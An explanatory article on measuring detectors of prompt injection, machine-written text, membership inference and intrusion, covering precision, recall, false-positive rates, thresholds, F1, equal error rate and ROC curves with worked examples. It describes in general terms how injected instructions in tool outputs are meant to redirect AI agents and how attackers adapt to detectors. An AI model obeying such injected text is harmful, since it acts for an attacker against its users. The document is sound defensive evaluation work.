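# Measuring detectors of adversarial behaviour: precision, recall, operating curves and confidence intervals at fixed false-positive rates

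## Scores, thresholds and error rates

In computer security and machine learning, a detector is a program that examines inputs one at a time and picks out those belonging to an unwanted or hidden class, such as hostile network traffic, text written by a language model, records used to train a model, or prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in an email or web page in the hope that an AI system reading it will obey them. Researchers test a detector by running it on inputs whose class they already know and counting its right and wrong answers. The main figures they report, recall, precision and the false-positive rate, are ratios of those counts with different denominators. Precision depends on the mix of classes in the test set as much as on the detector.

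### From a score to a decision

A typical detector computes a numerical score for each input. A higher score means that the input looks more like the class it is meant to detect. Whoever deploys the detector picks a threshold, and the detector flags every input whose score reaches it.

A very simple score comes from membership inference, the task of deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. A model's loss on a record measures how badly the model predicts that record. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so an unusually low loss suggests that the record was among them. The negative of the loss can therefore serve as a score, and a detector can declare "member" whenever that score exceeds a threshold. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses this score as its first illustration.

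The minus sign is there only to make higher scores point towards membership. Cui, Meng and Tang (2026), in *NormDetect*, do something similar for machine-written web posts. They start from Binoculars, an existing method that divides one measure of a text's predictability to language models by another. Machine text tends to have a low ratio, so they subtract the ratio from 1 and flag a post when the result is at or above the threshold. (Some authors write "at or above" and others "above", which matters only for inputs that land exactly on the threshold.)

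A detector's score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily the probability that a text is an attack. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen prompt-injection detectors on the text that software tools return to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user by calling such tools. One detector, PIGuard, gave a score of 1.00 to a banking tool's harmless confirmation of a password change. The default threshold for the detectors in Liu's study, 0.5, has no special significance and can be changed without retraining.

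It therefore helps to evaluate a detector's scores separately from its decisions. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) first tests whether attacks tend to score higher than benign prompts, then whether the allow-or-block decisions are acceptable under a limit on false alarms. A detector with good overall figures can still block too many legitimate prompts to be usable.

### The four counts

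Every input in a test is either an attack or benign, and the detector either flags it (a "positive") or lets it through. "Attack" here means anything in the class the detector is meant to find, so a machine-written abstract counts as an attack when the detector looks for machine-written text, even if its author meant no harm.

Suppose a detector's test set contains 1,000 attacks and 10,000 benign inputs. At the chosen threshold, the detector flags 900 of the attacks and 100 of the benign inputs.

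| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 900 true positives (TP) | 100 false negatives (FN) | 1,000 |
| Benign inputs | 100 false positives (FP) | 9,900 true negatives (TN) | 10,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |

Filling in such a table requires knowing which inputs are attacks, and researchers take care to establish this. Liu replayed the correct tool calls of two agent benchmarks with no attacker or language model involved, so every output was benign by construction. He then planted attacks, replayed the same calls, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the output of the same call in the clean run. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) took its human-written abstracts from articles published before ChatGPT existed. Carlini and colleagues trained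 a model on half of a public image collection, so they knew which images were in its training set.

Once a detector is in service, its operator can inspect the flagged inputs and separate true alarms from false ones, but missed attacks remain unlabelled among a great many benign inputs. Calculating recall requires the number of missed attacks, so recall figures nearly always come from tests.

### Recall, false-positive rate, precision and prevalence

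**Recall** is the share of attacks that the detector flags. Other names for it are the true-positive rate (TPR) and sensitivity.

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 900 / 1,000 = 90%

The **false-positive rate** (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags. Medical writers usually quote its complement, specificity, which is 99% here.

FPR = FP / (FP + TN) = 100 / 10,000 = 1%

**Precision** is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks.

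precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 900 / 1,000 = 90%

**Prevalence**, or the base rate, is the share of all inputs that are attacks. It does not depend on the detector.

prevalence = (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) = 1,000 / 11,000 ≈ 9.1%

Recall uses only the attack row of the table, and the FPR uses only the benign row. Precision uses the "flagged" column, which has one count from each row, so it depends on how many inputs of each kind the tester collected. If the tester had collected 20,000 benign inputs of the same sort instead of 10,000, the detector would flag about 200 of them. Recall and FPR would stay the same, but precision would drop to 900 / 1,100, or about 82%. Carlini and colleagues give this dependence as their reason for preferring the TPR and FPR in membership inference, where the prevalence of members is often unknown.

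In this invented example, recall and precision are both 90% only because the detector happens to flag 1,000 inputs and the test contains 1,000 attacks. The numbers of missed attacks and false positives also happen to match, at 100 each, but the detector misses 10% of the attacks and wrongly flags only 1% of the benign inputs.

A more common mistake is to confuse the FPR with the share of alarms that are false, which is 1 minus precision. The invented detector has an FPR of 1%, but 10% of its alarms are false. A vendor's claim of "1% false positives" could mean either, and asking for the denominator would settle which.

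### Moving the threshold

All of the figures so far belong to one threshold. The pair of FPR and recall that a detector has at one threshold is its **operating point**, so the invented detector, as tested, operates at an FPR of 1% and a recall of 90%. Here is the same detector, on the same 11,000 inputs, with the threshold in three places:

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Benign inputs flagged | Recall | FPR | Precision |
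|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 970 | 500 | 97% | 5% | 66% |
| As tested | 900 | 100 | 90% | 1% | 90% |
| Higher | 700 | 10 | 70% | 0.1% | 98.6% |

Lowering the threshold catches 70 more attacks but adds 400 false alarms. Raising it removes 90 of the 100 false alarms but misses 200 more attacks. Whether either change is a good idea depends on how much harm a missed attack and a false alarm each do, which the table does not measure. Precision or recall alone conveys little, because a seller could truthfully advertise this detector as having 97% recall or 98.6% precision, even though no row of the table has both.

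Recall and FPR can only fall or stay the same as the threshold rises, because a higher threshold never flags an input that a lower one let through. Precision usually rises, but it can fall, as it did for PIGuard on one of Liu's sets of outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks for agents. The set had 432 injected outputs and 585 benign ones. At the default threshold, PIGuard caught about 73% of the injected outputs and flagged 20% of the benign ones. At a threshold that brought the FPR down to 1%, it caught only nine injected outputs, or 2.1%. Precision calculated from those counts fell from about 73% to about 60%. The highest-scoring benign outputs scored as high as nearly all of the attacks, so raising the threshold to reduce false positives also removed most of the true positives.

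### What makes detection adversarial

The same four counts describe a medical test or a photo classifier, but an adversarial detector differs first in that someone chooses the attacks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology report of the US standards institute NIST, define an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. Unlike a disease, an attacker may read the detector's documentation and adapt. Recall is therefore always measured against a particular collection of attacks, and Liu calls his detection figures upper bounds because an attacker who targeted a specific detector would lower them. His false-positive results are not affected, since they come only from benign inputs.

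Attacks are also usually rare, and the benign stream is large. The standard example is network intrusion detection. If a company's network opens ten million connections a day, nearly all of them innocent, even an FPR of 0.1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms daily, and analysts would have to find any real intrusions among them. Rarity lowers precision as the extra benign inputs did above, but by much more. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), one prompt-injection detector's precision falls from 0.893 to 0.070 when injections go from one input in ten to one in a thousand, with the detector and threshold unchanged.

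Prompt injection has both features. The attacker writes a calendar entry or a product review that some agent will later read, and a detector screens every tool output before the agent sees it, nearly all of which are benign. A single task can produce several outputs, so an FPR is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts outputs or tasks. In Liu's clean AgentDojo data, 97 tasks produced 339 tool outputs. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs, but it would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks, because one flagged output is enough to stop a task.

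Machine-written text fits the pattern less well, because the positives are not rare. Nakajima and Mizuno report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened one track in 2026 with a commercial detector and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that about 35% of new websites published by mid-2025 were AI-generated or AI-assisted. Both figures depend on what a classifier or screening process flagged, so neither is the true prevalence, but both are far above one in a thousand. A low FPR is desirable here because a false positive harms a person, who may have to contest the verdict or may lose a paper or an account. A false negative instead harms the reviewers and editors who take the text for its author's own.

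Membership inference fits the description of adversarial detection even more loosely. The detector is the attack, and the person running it is either an intruder or an auditor checking how much a model reveals about its training data. It looks for training records, which no one disguises individually, though the model's owner may train the model in a way that hides them. A low FPR also matters for a different reason here. Carlini and colleagues argue that confidently identifying even a few people in a sensitive dataset breaches their privacy, and that a method only slightly better than guessing about everyone achieves little.

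### Confidence intervals

Measured recall varies with the sample of attacks used in the test. The invented detector flagged 900 of 1,000 attacks, but at the same threshold it might flag 889 or 912 of a fresh 1,000 from the same source. Its true recall is the share it would flag if the supply of such attacks were endless, and 90% is an estimate of that. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that accounts for this sampling variation. For 900 flagged out of 1,000, a 95% interval runs from about 88% to 92%. The 95% means that if many testers each drew their own sample and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true recall, though a tester cannot tell whether their own interval does.

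The interval matters most when the count behind a figure is small. Nakajima and Mizuno sent 5,000 human-written abstracts to Pangram, the commercial detector that NeurIPS used, and it labelled one of them as AI-generated. The measured FPR is 0.02%, with a 95% interval from 0.0005% to 0.11%, so the data are compatible with rates from one false flag in 200,000 abstracts to one in about 900. The abstracts all came from *PNAS* between 2009 and 2018, and the interval reflects only the sampling error in drawing 5,000 from that pool. It doesn't account for differences between *PNAS* abstracts and other writing, such as student essays.

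## Recall, accuracy and F1 quoted at one threshold

A detector that flags every input has a recall of 100%, but its FPR is also 100%. A detector that flags inputs by coin toss catches about half of the attacks and wrongly flags about half of the benign inputs. Random flagging gives a recall roughly equal to the FPR, so recall is evidence of detection only to the extent that it exceeds the FPR at the same threshold. A product that "catches 90% of attacks" is good if its FPR is 1%, but no better than random flagging if its FPR is 90%.

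A detector can come close to flagging everything without anyone intending it. Some detectors cut a document into short windows, score each window, and flag the document if any window reaches the threshold. If such a detector wrongly flags 1% of benign windows and the errors are independent, it flags a benign document of N windows with probability 1 − 0.99^N. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives this probability as 98% for a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. In that study's tests at a threshold of 0.5, recall stayed close to 100% almost everywhere while the FPR rose with document length, so recall alone would not have revealed the problem with long documents.

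### The default threshold of 0.5

Many comparisons set every detector's threshold to 0.5, but this can put two detectors at different operating points even if they rank inputs identically. For example, suppose a detector's scores lie between 0 and 1, and each score is replaced with its square root. The ranking doesn't change, so the detector can still reach exactly the same operating points. But an input that scored 0.25 now scores 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 flags everything that a threshold of 0.25 used to flag. Recall and FPR both rise or stay the same, although the detector is no better at telling attacks from benign inputs.

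A shared threshold can therefore put two detectors at very different FPRs. Here are two invented detectors, A and B, tested on the same inputs:

| Thresholds | A: recall | A: FPR | B: recall | B: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 0.5 | 90% | 10% | 70% | 1% |
| A raised to 0.97, B at 0.5 | 55% | 1% | 70% | 1% |
| A at 0.5, B lowered to 0.2 | 90% | 10% | 82% | 10% |

At a threshold of 0.5, detector A's recall is 20 points higher than B's, but A flags ten times as many benign inputs. When both detectors are set to an FPR of 1%, B's recall is 15 points higher. At an FPR of 10%, A's is 8 points higher. A is therefore the better choice for someone who can tolerate an FPR of 10%, and B for someone who can tolerate only 1%, but a reader who saw only the recall figures at 0.5 would choose A in either case.

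Published comparisons have this problem too. *Llama Guard* (2023), which introduced Meta's filter for harmful content, compares the precision, recall and F1 of five moderation tools, each at a threshold of 0.5. Recall ranges from 21.9% for Perspective API to 94.7% for GPT-4. The comparison omits FPRs, but their ratios can be calculated if the tools all ran on the same prompts, because the number of false positives per harmful prompt equals recall × (1 − precision) / precision. That is 0.37 for GPT-4 and 0.036 for OpenAI's moderation service, which had a recall of 25.0%. GPT-4's FPR was therefore about ten times as high, and these figures don't show how much of its lead in recall would remain if both tools had the same FPR.

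Adjusting the threshold sometimes removes a difference in recall between two detectors. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) compared LLM Guard and Vigil, two packages that scan prompts for attacks. Vigil at first had lower recall but far fewer false positives. When the testers changed its threshold to the recommended 0.98, its recall rose to match LLM Guard's and its false positives increased only slightly.

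The practice matters because default FPRs vary widely. Among the fifteen prompt-injection detectors that Liu tested, they ranged from 0% to over 90% on harmless tool outputs. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) report figures for four detectors both at a threshold of 0.5 and at a common FPR. They tested two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, Meta's current prompt-injection detector; Jev, a commercial model trained to output probabilities; and GPT-5.5 prompted to act as a judge. The test set had 41,981 attacks and 5,630 benign inputs.

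| Detector | Recall at 0.5 | FPR at 0.5 | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 82.9% | 13.0% | 8.4% |
| Jev | 35.1% | 4.8% | 12.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 9.2% | 14.3% | 0.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 6.8% | 10.0% | 1.2% |

The judge catches more than twice as many attacks as Jev at a threshold of 0.5, but fewer at an FPR of 1%. At 0.5, both Prompt Guard models have a lower recall than FPR, so they do worse on this test set than flagging at random. Lan and colleagues publish no confidence intervals, and only about 56 benign inputs lie above the threshold that gives a 1% FPR, so a fresh sample might reverse the order of Jev and the judge at that FPR. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the fall in the judge's recall from 82.9% to 8.4%.

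### Accuracy

**Accuracy** is the share of all inputs, attacks and benign together, that the detector classifies correctly.

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − FPR)

The second form shows that accuracy weights the two error rates by the class mix of the test set and counts a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. Each accuracy figure also applies to only one threshold. Authors often quote the highest accuracy over all thresholds, which means using the threshold that made the fewest errors on that particular mix.

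When attacks are rare, a program that never flags anything is very accurate. If one input in a thousand is an attack, its accuracy is 99.9%, compared with 99.0% for the hypothetical detector that flags 90% of attacks and 1% of benign inputs.

When attacks are common, flagging everything is accurate instead. Attacks make up 88.2% of the test set that Lan and colleagues used, so a program that flagged every input would have an accuracy of 88.2%. The GPT-5.5 judge missed 7,163 attacks and wrongly flagged about 730 benign inputs, which works out at 83.4%. It had the highest recall of the four detectors at 0.5, and it still loses on accuracy to a program with no ability to detect anything. (Lan and colleagues don't report accuracy, so they do not make this mistake.)

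The same scoring function can also give very different accuracies when the mix of legitimate users and impostors changes. *Robust Performance Metrics for Authentication Systems* (Sugrim, Liu and colleagues, 2019) showed this for systems that recognise a person from, say, their typing or their signature. Here the "positive" class is the legitimate user, so recall is the share of legitimate users' attempts that the system accepts, and the FPR is the share of impostors' attempts that it accepts. The paper used a poor scoring function and 2,000 measurements. When half of the measurements came from legitimate users, the best accuracy was about 60%. When only 10% did, it was about 90%, because the best threshold rejected nearly everyone.

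### F1

**F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Authors use F1 for rare classes because its formula leaves out true negatives, so a program that never flags anything gets an F1 of 0 however many benign inputs it correctly ignores. Like accuracy, F1 depends on the threshold and the class mix, which affects it through precision. The invented detector with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1% has an F1 of 0.90 when there is one attack for every ten benign inputs. When one input in a thousand is an attack, its precision is about 8% and its F1 is 0.15. F1 scores measured on different class mixes are therefore not comparable.

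F1, the remedy for rare attacks, is also misleading when attacks are common. A program that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence, so its F1 is 2 × prevalence / (1 + prevalence). That is 0.67 on a balanced test set and 0.94 on the test set Lan and colleagues used, which is higher than the 0.90 the GPT-5.5 judge would get there.

Two detectors can have the same F1 score on the same test set but behave very differently. Suppose the test set contains 1,000 attacks. One detector catches all of them and raises 222 false alarms, while another catches 818 and raises no false alarms. Both have an F1 of 0.90. A bank that must not let an attack through would choose the first, and an email service that must not lose its customers' messages would choose the second. F1 doesn't distinguish between the detectors because it treats precision and recall as equally important,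 which may not match any user's priorities.

The choice of threshold is as much a problem for F1 as it is for recall. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* concludes from its tests on long documents that F1 at a fixed threshold measures where the threshold happens to fall. The detector ranked attacks above benign inputs almost perfectly at every length, but its false positives at a threshold of 0.5, which affect F1, changed with length.

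### Equal error rate

The **equal error rate** (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the FPR equals the miss rate (1 minus recall). It is common in research on biometrics and authentication. For the invented detector, lowering the threshold reduced the miss rate from 10% to 3% and raised the FPR from 1% to 5%, so its EER lies between 3% and 5%.

Both rates are calculated within a class, so the EER doesn't depend on prevalence, which is an advantage over accuracy and F1. But it describes the detector only at the threshold where the two rates are equal, and few operators would choose to run it there. On the network with ten million connections a day, a detector with an EER of 4% would raise about 400,000 false alarms daily at that threshold.

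Two detectors with the same EER may perform very differently at other thresholds. Suppose C and D both have an EER of 10% on a test with 1,000 attacks and 10,000 benign inputs. With C, 100 of the benign inputs score higher than every attack, so a threshold that allows an FPR of 1% catches no attacks. With D, 700 of the attacks score higher than every benign input, so D can catch 70% of the attacks with no false positives.

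Sugrim and colleagues found a milder case in real data when they rebuilt two published systems. A signature checker, tested on the SVC2004 dataset, had an EER of 18.5%, slightly better than the 19.8% for Touchalytics, which recognises people by how they touch a screen. But at an FPR of 10%, the signature checker accepted about 60% of legitimate attempts and Touchalytics accepted about 80%. An engineer who switched to the system with the lower EER would reject about twice as many legitimate attempts at that FPR.

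### Prompt Guard at three thresholds

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) tested how the first version of Prompt Guard, a detector Meta released in 2024, would perform at an FPR low enough for a service to accept. They ran it on about 24,000 inputs: ordinary chat requests, tasks of the kind applications send to a language model, and similar tasks containing an injected instruction. As far as they could establish, none of the data overlapped with Prompt Guard's training set.

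| Threshold | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (default) | 22.8% | 2.9% |
| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.0% |

Even at a threshold of 0.999, the FPR was well above 1% because many benign inputs scored extremely close to 1. The testers had to adjust the threshold at the fifth decimal place to exclude enough of them. Lowering the FPR from 2.9% to 1.0% reduced the detector's recall by nearly half.

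Jacob and colleagues judged the default setting unfit for practical use. They doubted that any model provider would want a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use, though they accepted that catching 22.8% of attacks might be useful in some contexts. They contrasted their result with Meta's own evaluation, from which they cite a recall of 71% at an FPR of 1%. The two FPRs are practically the same, so the threshold cannot explain the gap, and the most obvious remaining explanation is the test data. Meta's evaluation, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), used five datasets, two of them drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

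The case study has two weaknesses. First, Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds on the test data, which they say in retrospect they should not have done. Second, the figures depend on how they interpreted Prompt Guard, a poorly documented model with separate outputs for "injection" and "jailbreak" (an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules). The "injection" output flagged harmless inputs such as "hello!", so after consulting the developers they used the "jailbreak" output instead.

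Their results also include a real example of two detectors changing rank as the FPR changes. At an FPR of 1%, InjecGuard caught 20.4% of attacks and Prompt Guard caught 12.8%. Prompt Guard was ahead at 0.1%, by 9.4% to 6.6%, but InjecGuard was ahead again at 0.05%, by 4.3% to 1.5%. Even someone who has already decided to keep false alarms rare must therefore specify the FPR to say which detector has higher recall.

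Meta has since replaced the model. Later tests of the old version largely support the case study's verdict. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Meta's paper on the successor, reports that the first version had a recall of 21.2% at an FPR of 1% on English prompts. *PIShield* (2025) tested Prompt Guard at a range of thresholds on several datasets and found that its FPR, its miss rate or both were high at every threshold.

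*LlamaFirewall* reports a recall of 97.5% at an FPR of 1% for the successor, Prompt Guard 2. At the same FPR, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 69.4% of the injections in one of Liu's AgentDojo sets and only 1.2% of the attacks in the test by Lan and colleagues. Because these figures come with an FPR, they are far more informative than recall at a threshold of 0.5. The highest is still about eighty times the lowest, because the tests used different attacks and benign inputs.

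### Two audits of published figures

Sugrim and colleagues surveyed 35 papers, published in leading venues from 2016 to 2018, that proposed authentication systems based on machine learning. These papers reported the FPR more often than any other figure, usually alongside recall or the miss rate. Authors commonly held one of the two rates constant and optimised the other, often without justifying the fixed value. Only 16 of the papers plotted an ROC curve, which shows recall against the FPR over all thresholds.

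In 23 of the 35 papers, the test data contained unequal numbers of measurements from legitimate users and impostors. This follows from a common design in which a team takes the same number of measurements from each participant, then treats one person as the device's owner and the rest as impostors. With 20 participants, a system that rejects everyone is then 95% accurate. Seven papers directly compared systems by a single summary such as the equal error rate (EER), and 17 left out settings needed to rebuild the system.

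Sugrim and colleagues also tried to rank the surveyed systems by their best published figures, listing the top five by EER, by accuracy and by FPR. Twelve different systems fill the fifteen places, and none appears in all three lists. This is partly because the papers did not all report the same metrics, so a system could be missing from a list only because its paper left out that metric.

A more recent audit, *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026), covered only network intrusion detectors that use quantum computation, mostly in simulation. It applied a stricter test by trying to recover the FPR and the recall at the same operating point. Of 25 articles selected by an earlier review, 21 met the audit's criteria, and five yielded a total of 24 usable points.

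The auditors could examine the methods of ten of the other articles. Some gave only an F1 score, or averages over several classes. Some did not state how many benign inputs and attacks the test contained. Others did not make clear which class was which, or whether the rows of a results table were the true classes or the predicted ones. Some tables were images that the auditors could not retrieve. They found no full text for the remaining six articles and do not count these as failures to report, so the fairer fraction is five out of fifteen.

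Each of the 24 points has a weakness. Ten come from results that the original authors described as training results, and four from models that their authors had adjusted after seeing the test results. Another four come from tables that give percentages without counts. Such a table shows what share of each attack type the detector missed, but overall recall also depends on how common each type was, so it can only be narrowed to a range, such as 96% to 100%. The last six come from two articles, and the auditors could not verify that the test data in either were independent of the model's development.

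One of those two articles shows what a pair of rates adds to accuracy. On 9,251 benign records and 11,332 attacks, a quantum classifier had an accuracy of 95.0% and a random forest, a standard non-quantum method, had 93.6%. The quantum classifier raised 328 fewer false alarms but missed 31 more attacks. Most operators would probably accept that trade-off, but they could not see it from the accuracies alone.

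Neither audit supports a claim about security research as a whole. Sugrim and colleagues covered one field over about two years. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues reused a selection that another team had already filtered for quality, and they warn against generalising from it. They used an AI assistant for both passes of the data extraction and then validated the results themselves, but did not document an independent second extraction by people.

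### The case for a single number

Quoting one number is defensible, because a leaderboard needs a column to sort by and a reader with thirty abstracts to get through needs a summary. Sugrim and colleagues accept this and would allow accuracy and the EER in abstracts and introductions, provided that the full curves follow. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* uses a single number to set thresholds. It compares several families of models and chooses all of their thresholds by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for benign inputs, which keeps the larger class from dominating. It also reports recall at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10%.

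Leaderboards need a single number to rank detectors, but they can sort by recall at an FPR of 1% as easily as by accuracy or F1. A buyer might want to know this number, which is the share of attacks the detector would catch if it could wrongly flag only one benign input in a hundred. It can be the wrong measure for a buyer who needs an FPR of 0.1%, as the example of InjecGuard and Prompt Guard shows, but the assumed FPR is clear from the metric's name.

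Quoting a single number does little harm when one detector is better at every FPR. The best detector that Jacob and colleagues trained caught 94.8% of attacks at an FPR of 1%, compared with 20.4% for the best older one, and it also led at every other FPR they tried. Almost any summary taken at matched FPRs would have ranked it first. But a reader who has only the summary cannot tell whether one detector leads at every FPR.

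Accuracy is also defensible when the test set has the same class mix as the traffic, the threshold is the one the operator will use, and a missed attack does exactly as much harm as a false alarm. Under those conditions, the errors of the most accurate detector do the least total harm. The three conditions seldom hold together when attacks are rare. Some tools return only a verdict, with no score, so a tester can report only one operating point. Even then, the tester has already counted the false positives and can report the FPR next to the recall by adding one column.

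A ranking of detectors by recall at a fixed FPR may not carry over from one benchmark to another. Liu ranked detectors by recall at an FPR of 1% on AgentDojo and on BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.01 between the two.

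## The ROC curve and the area under it

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's recall against its FPR at every threshold, so readers can look up the operating point they care about instead of accepting the one the author chose. The name dates from the Second World War, when radar engineers developed the method. It later spread to psychology, medicine and machine learning. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (Gneiting and Vogel, 2018) reports that nearly 8,000 papers used it in 2017.

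### Drawing the curve by hand

Suppose a detector has scored five attacks and five benign inputs. The method in *ROC Graphs* (Fawcett, 2003) for drawing the curve is to sort the inputs from highest score to lowest, start with a threshold above every score, and lower it past one score at a time.

| Threshold | Input with that score | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | none | 0% | 0% |
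| 0.95 | attack | 20% | 0% |
| 0.90 | attack | 40% | 0% |
| 0.80 | benign | 40% | 20% |
| 0.70 | attack | 60% | 20% |
| 0.60 | one attack, one benign | 80% | 40% |
| 0.40 | benign | 80% | 60% |
| 0.30 | attack | 100% | 60% |
| 0.20 | benign | 100% | 80% |
| 0.10 | benign | 100% | 100% |

The ROC curve plots recall on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis. Each flagged attack moves the curve up by a fifth, and each flagged benign input moves it right by a fifth. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. A perfect detector's curve runs straight up the left edge and then along the top. Random flagging gives the diagonal, where recall equals the FPR.

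No threshold separates the two inputs that score 0.60, one an attack and one benign. If the program that draws the curve counted the attack first, the curve would go up and then right, overstating the detector's performance. Counting the benign input first would understate it. Fawcett's method counts every input with the same score before drawing a straight line to the next point, here a diagonal from an FPR of 20% and a recall of 60% to an FPR of 40% and a recall of 80%.

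Gneiting and Vogel point out that the points along such a line correspond to random decisions. To operate halfway along it, the detector would flag everything above 0.60 and toss a coin for each input at exactly 0.60. This matters when a language model scores inputs from 1 to 10, because many inputs will share a score. If it gives its top score to 5% of benign inputs, no threshold has an FPR between 0% and 5%, and the operator could reach a recall quoted "at 1% FPR" only by flagging a random subset of the top-scored inputs.

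Only the order of the scores affects the curve. In one of Fawcett's examples, a classifier scores six positives above 0.999 and four negatives between 0.45 and 0.68. Its ROC curve is perfect because every positive scores higher than every negative. But its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is 80%, because two of the negatives score above 0.5.

The curve also stays the same when prevalence changes, because neither recall nor the FPR depends on the class mix. Replacing each benign input in the table with a hundred copies would not move any point. This holds only if the extra inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones. If a service adds a new kind of customer whose harmless messages look more like attacks, the curve will change.

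### Slope and likelihood ratio

Let f₁(s) be the density of attack scores at s, and f₀(s) the density of benign scores. If the operator lowers the threshold from s by a tiny amount δ, recall rises by f₁(s) × δ and the FPR rises by f₀(s) × δ. The slope of the curve at that threshold is therefore f₁(s) / f₀(s).

slope = f₁(s) / f₀(s)

The slope of the ROC curve at the threshold s is the **likelihood ratio** of the score s, which is how many times more common that score is among attacks than among benign inputs. Where the slope is 20, each extra percentage point of FPR adds about 20 percentage points of recall.

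The slope formula follows from the definitions alone. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, flagging inputs in descending order of likelihood ratio also gives the highest possible recall at every FPR. If we divide all possible inputs into small groups, flagging a group adds its share of the attacks to recall and its share of the benign inputs to the FPR. An operator with a fixed FPR limit should therefore start with the groups that give the most recall per unit of FPR, which are those with the highest likelihood ratios. *Identifying Phase Space Boundaries with Voronoi Tessellations* (2016), a particle physics paper, makes this argument graphically. Each group contributes a line segment whose slope is its likelihood ratio, and the curve is highest when the steepest segments come first.

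The best curve therefore gets steadily flatter from left to right, or in mathematical terms, is concave. Medlock and Oppenheim (2020), in *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests*, proved that, conversely, if thresholding a score gives a concave curve, no other rule based on that score does better. Where a curve gets steeper as it moves right, the detector has ranked some inputs in the wrong order. Curves from small samples nearly always have such places by chance.

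PIGuard's ROC curve on AgentDojo appears to dip below the straight line from the origin to its default operating point. Recall is about 73% at the default threshold, where the FPR is 20%, and 2.1% at a stricter threshold, where the FPR is 1%. The curve's average slope is therefore about 2 up to the stricter point and nearly 4 between the two points. Flagging a random one in twenty of the outputs above the default threshold would also give an FPR of 1%, but with a higher recall of about 3.7%. Only about fifteen outputs scored above the stricter threshold, though, so chance could easily explain the difference.

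Detector designers rarely know the two densities. In adversarial settings, the attacker can also change one of them, so a ranking that was optimal for earlier attacks may work poorly on later ones.

### The area under the curve as a ranking probability

The area under the ROC curve (**AUC**) is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random flagging. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input, with ties counting half.

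To prove this, suppose the test set has N benign inputs, and divide the area under the curve into N vertical strips of width 1/N, one for each benign input. If there are no ties, the height of each strip is the share of attacks that score higher than its benign input, which is the recall when the threshold is at that input's score. The total area is the average of these shares, which equals the share of all attack-benign pairs in which the attack scores higher. If an attack and a benign input tie, the curve rises diagonally across the strip, so the tied attack adds half the area it would add if it scored higher.

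The five attacks and five benign inputs in the table form 25 pairs. The benign input at 0.80 scores below two attacks. The one at 0.60 scores below three and ties with a fourth, which adds 3.5 because a tie counts as half. The one at 0.40 scores below four attacks, and the last two score below all five. The total is 19.5 out of 25, so the AUC is 0.78.

For scores that vary continuously, the same argument gives

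AUC = ∫ P(attack score > s) × f₀(s) ds = P(attack score > benign score)

### Two detectors with an AUC of 0.90

Gneiting and Vogel propose calling a score "strong" if its AUC is between 0.85 and 0.95. The two invented detectors below both have an AUC of exactly 0.90, so both would count as strong.

The bell-curve detector gives benign inputs normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its scores for attacks have the same spread but a higher mean, d. Its AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so an AUC of 0.90 requires d ≈ 1.81. The detector's recall at any FPR is Φ(d + Φ⁻¹(FPR)).

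The split detector gives 80% of attacks a higher score than any benign input. It can't distinguish the remaining 20% from benign inputs, so their scores have the same distribution as benign scores. Its AUC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, and its recall is 0.8 + 0.2 × FPR.

| FPR | Bell-curve detector: recall | Split detector: recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 80.0% |
| 1% | 30.4% | 80.2% |
| 10% | 70.2% | 82.0% |
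| 50% | 96.5% | 90.0% |

At an FPR of 0.1%, the split detector catches eight times as many attacks as the bell-curve detector. The bell-curve detector makes up the difference in AUC at FPRs above about 21%, where few operators would work. The AUC weights all FPRs equally, so even perfect recall at every FPR up to 1% would add only 0.01 to it.

The split detector is not better in every respect. If an attacker discovers which 20% of attacks it can't recognise and uses only those, the detector's recall will fall to the FPR.

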